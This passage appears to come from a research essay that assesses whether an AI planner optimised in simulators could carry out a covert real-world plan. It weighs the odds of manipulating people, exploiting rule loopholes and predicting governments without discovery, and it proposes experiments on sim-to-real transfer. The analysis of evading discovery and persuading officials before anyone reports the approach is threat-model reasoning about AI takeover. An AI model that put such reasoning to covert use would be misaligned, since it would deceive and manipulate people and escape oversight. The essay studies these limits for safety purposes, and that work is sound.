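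Replanning therefore helps more than any plausible improvement to the original plan, as long as most failures can be repaired. A failed step that exposes the planner usually can't be. If half of all failures lead to discovery and discovery ends the attempt, the planner can't do better than the middle column. That limit matters more for a secret plan than for a company's pricing strategy, because a company can correct its mistakes openly.

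### How the type of move affects transfer

The odds for each step depend heavily on what the planner is trying to do. The evidence is best for moves that are short and easy to check:

| Type of move | Likely transfer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using gaps in written rules | Good for finding a gap, uncertain for profiting from it | Moderate |
| Persuading people to make a cheap choice | Fair to good | Moderate |
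| Persuading people to act against their own interests | Unknown | Weak |
| Predicting a government in a crisis | Poor | Weak, but consistent |

A simulator that copies the rules faithfully also copies their gaps. SocioHack's plans have not been tried in reality, but they matched most of the known fixes to real regulations. Using a loophole may take only a few steps, and a lawyer can check the plan before anyone acts on it. The simulator is more likely to be wrong about enforcement, such as whether a judge will accept a literal reading of the rule or how soon the regulator will amend it.

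The sales pitches that El and Zou optimised on simulated customers worked about equally well on real people. The 283-person study found no such transfer from a role-playing simulator, so the quality of the simulated people matters. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could personalise its arguments, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. But people can change their minds in a debate without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to an earlier set of tests, in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

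Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that a person is clearly better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. AI Impacts takes a middle position, arguing that nobody could choose the perfect argument by simulating a particular person's brain, because the simulation would stop matching the real brain within about a second. Persuasion could still rely on general knowledge of how people behave, but its limits might be fairly low.

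A planner may not need to persuade any particular person. Suppose an approach works on 5% of people. It would probably fail with one chosen official, but it would work on at least one of 100 employees 99% of the time if their responses are independent. But if 5% of those who refuse report the approach, the chance of persuading someone before anyone reports it falls to about 51%. A simulator that gets the persuasion rate right but leaves out the reporting would make the plan look almost certain to succeed.

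Governments in a crisis are the hardest to predict. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at forecasting rare, surprising events such as revolutions. Their scepticism grew partly from finding serious methodological flaws in research on predicting civil wars, according to a Carnegie Endowment episode description. In GPS-Bench, models could barely predict what an organisation would do next. In wargames with human players, models often made different choices from the humans.

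Good forecasting scores would not fully answer this concern. A forecaster can check a prediction about whether a government will fall against what happened. A strategist needs to know how the government would respond to each of several moves, but sees only the response to the move it makes. A model could therefore match the best human forecasters on elections and still be poor at choosing between an ultimatum and an offer.

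### What would settle the disagreement

Tests of transfer would be more informative if researchers could tell which part of a simulator had failed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, offer a way to do this for agents built on large general-purpose models. They divide the causes of the gap among what the agent observes, the actions available to it, how the world responds and what counts as success. They also suggest a stress test for each, which researchers could adapt to a simulated legislature:

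| Source of the gap | Test for a software agent | Equivalent for a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Add typing errors or change the user's language | Give the planner late or misleading reports of members' positions |
| Action | Add tools with confusingly similar names | Offer several similar procedures, only one of which applies |
| Response | Make tools time out or return partial results | Have members stall, defect or pass half of the proposal |
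| Reward | Add hidden fees and delays | Count legal costs, lost allies and later repeal |

Changing one row at a time would show which kind of error does the most damage. Liu and colleagues give an example in which only the observation changes. When requests to use software tools were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the tool required English ones. A political planner could similarly find the right ally and argument but fail because it filed the proposal in the wrong form.

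Much of the disagreement depends on whether a planner can detect where its model fails. If it can, it can avoid those areas, as the four-legged robot's search did after about ten real trials. Researchers could test this with negotiations between paid volunteers, where results come quickly. The planner would estimate in advance how likely each move was to go as simulated. The moves would have to come from its own search, where overconfidence is most likely. Out of 100 moves that it rated at 95%, about 95 should go as simulated if it can detect where its model fails, compared with only 68 in the worst case in the calculation above.

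The amount of real feedback a planner gets before it has to commit also matters. An experiment could give several planners the same simulator but let them try zero, five or fifty moves on real people before a final wargame against human teams. In half of the games, the planner could revise its strategy during the game. If planners with no trials did nearly as well as those with fifty, the lack of resets would matter less than Barak and Edelman suggest. If success required both trials and revision, an institution that offers few chances to experiment would be much harder to plan against. Distinguishing a success rate of 36% from one of 60% would take about 70 games per condition, which is a lot for wargames with experts but feasible with students.

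The main remaining question is whether different simulators make the same mistakes. There is reason to expect that they do, because most are language models trained on similar text, and simulated customers tended to be easier to deal with than real ones. Researchers could test this by running the same moves through several simulators, including at least one built without a language model, and comparing the predictions with what real people did. Two simulators that each misjudge 5% of moves should both be wrong on 2 or 3 moves in a thousand if their errors are independent, and on about 26 if half their errors are shared. The moves would have to be new, so that no simulator could have memorised the outcomes. The 68 pending measures that Le and colleagues set aside are new enough, but at these error rates both simulators would be wrong on fewer than two of them, even if half their errors were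 shared.

Liu and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether larger models close these gaps without targeted work. Repeating any of the three tests with models of different sizes could also answer that question.
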